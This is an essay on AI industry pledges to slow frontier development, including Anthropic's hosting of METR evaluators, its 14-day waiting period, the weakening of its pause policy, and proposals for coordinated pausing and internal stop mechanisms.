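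Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay. But he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Two people can therefore agree that "we must pace the frontier" and disagree about whether anyone must slow their research.

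Anthropic had largely carried out its promise by 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them in public. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what reviewers could publish.

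OpenAI's matching promise is harder to assess. In October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described it as something OpenAI had promised to do. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company had fully kept the commitment. He thought it was good that they were admitting evaluators, but said they weren't giving them an employee's full access because they had intellectual property to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

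Evaluators slow a company down only if somebody acts on their findings. Anthropic's first measures on speed itself came with the second essay, on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. It had also delayed training its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay will last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its safety by then.

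The 14 days are less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommended. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 85. If six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

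Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that outsiders can't tell whether the delay happened as described, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger believes the company did postpone something, since it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the waiting period exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. The METR staff inside the company might be able to check both the delay and the waiting period, if their access extends that far and they are free to publish the answer.

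### What happens to a promise when rivals don't share it?

Anthropic's earlier scaling policy went further than this, committing the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

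Anthropic took this step alone in September, seven months after withdrawing a larger promise. The two decisions are consistent if one compares the burdens of each commitment. Hosting evaluators takes office space and staff time and may embarrass the company, but the company can keep up with its rivals while they work. A pause might make it lose the race. Under the new policy, Anthropic need not pause when a rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

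If Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, the change helped outsiders by letting them know that in advance. But a promise that depends on the size of a lead gives rivals a much less definite commitment to match than an unconditional promise does, because they can't easily tell whether it is in force.

According to Tech Trenches, by June Anthropic had made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would never slow down. In Granovetter's terms, if each of six companies will slow down only after the other five have, each has a threshold of five and none starts. They could still sign an agreement that takes effect once all six have joined, but one refusal would block it. An agreement that needed only three leading companies to take effect would be easier to reach, if those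 three could accept some gains by the rest.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds them to this. In others, they agree in advance to pause together, or share a single auditor and all pause if any of their models fails. In the strictest, the law requires them to pause. A shared auditor would address the complaint that companies judge their own safety. However, competitors who agree to hold back may face problems under competition law, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, acknowledged.

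Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, doubt that such commitments can control the overall pace. "Each company can slow its own pace", they write. "None can slow the others." A company or country that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. One estimate puts the computing contracts that Anthropic signed in the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion, and the company can't easily undo them.

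This is right about control, but companies can still influence one another. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become much more interested in it. He has a motive to believe this, since it justifies his company's strategy, but Altman's quick response to the promise about evaluators is consistent with it. That promise didn't require OpenAI to slow down, though, so a 60-day waiting period would be a harder test of this influence.

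Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to say publicly who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. They don't ask anyone to slow down. An adequate answer to their questions contains a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested in front of an independent observer. By that standard, the July letter contains no answer. Anthropic's waiting period has a date and a number, but it won't meet the last requirement until an outsider confirms that the company has kept to it.

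They call publishing these answers the first rung of a ladder. A company can do this alone within a week without revealing anything about its technology. The next rungs are a contract that lets an outsider stop the work, and then a law. In support, they examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line, and found that almost all began as a rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. This is encouraging, but a list of remembered safeguards will leave out most of the rules that one party adopted and everybody else ignored.

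The Toyota cord works because nobody may punish a worker for pulling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want similar protection for employees who object to a decision, with a supervisor keeping their names out of the public record. That would make people who are afraid to go first more willing to object, without requiring hundreds of people to sign a pledge. The researcher can find out whether her company has anything like it by asking her manager who could stop the next training run and whether that person has ever stopped one.
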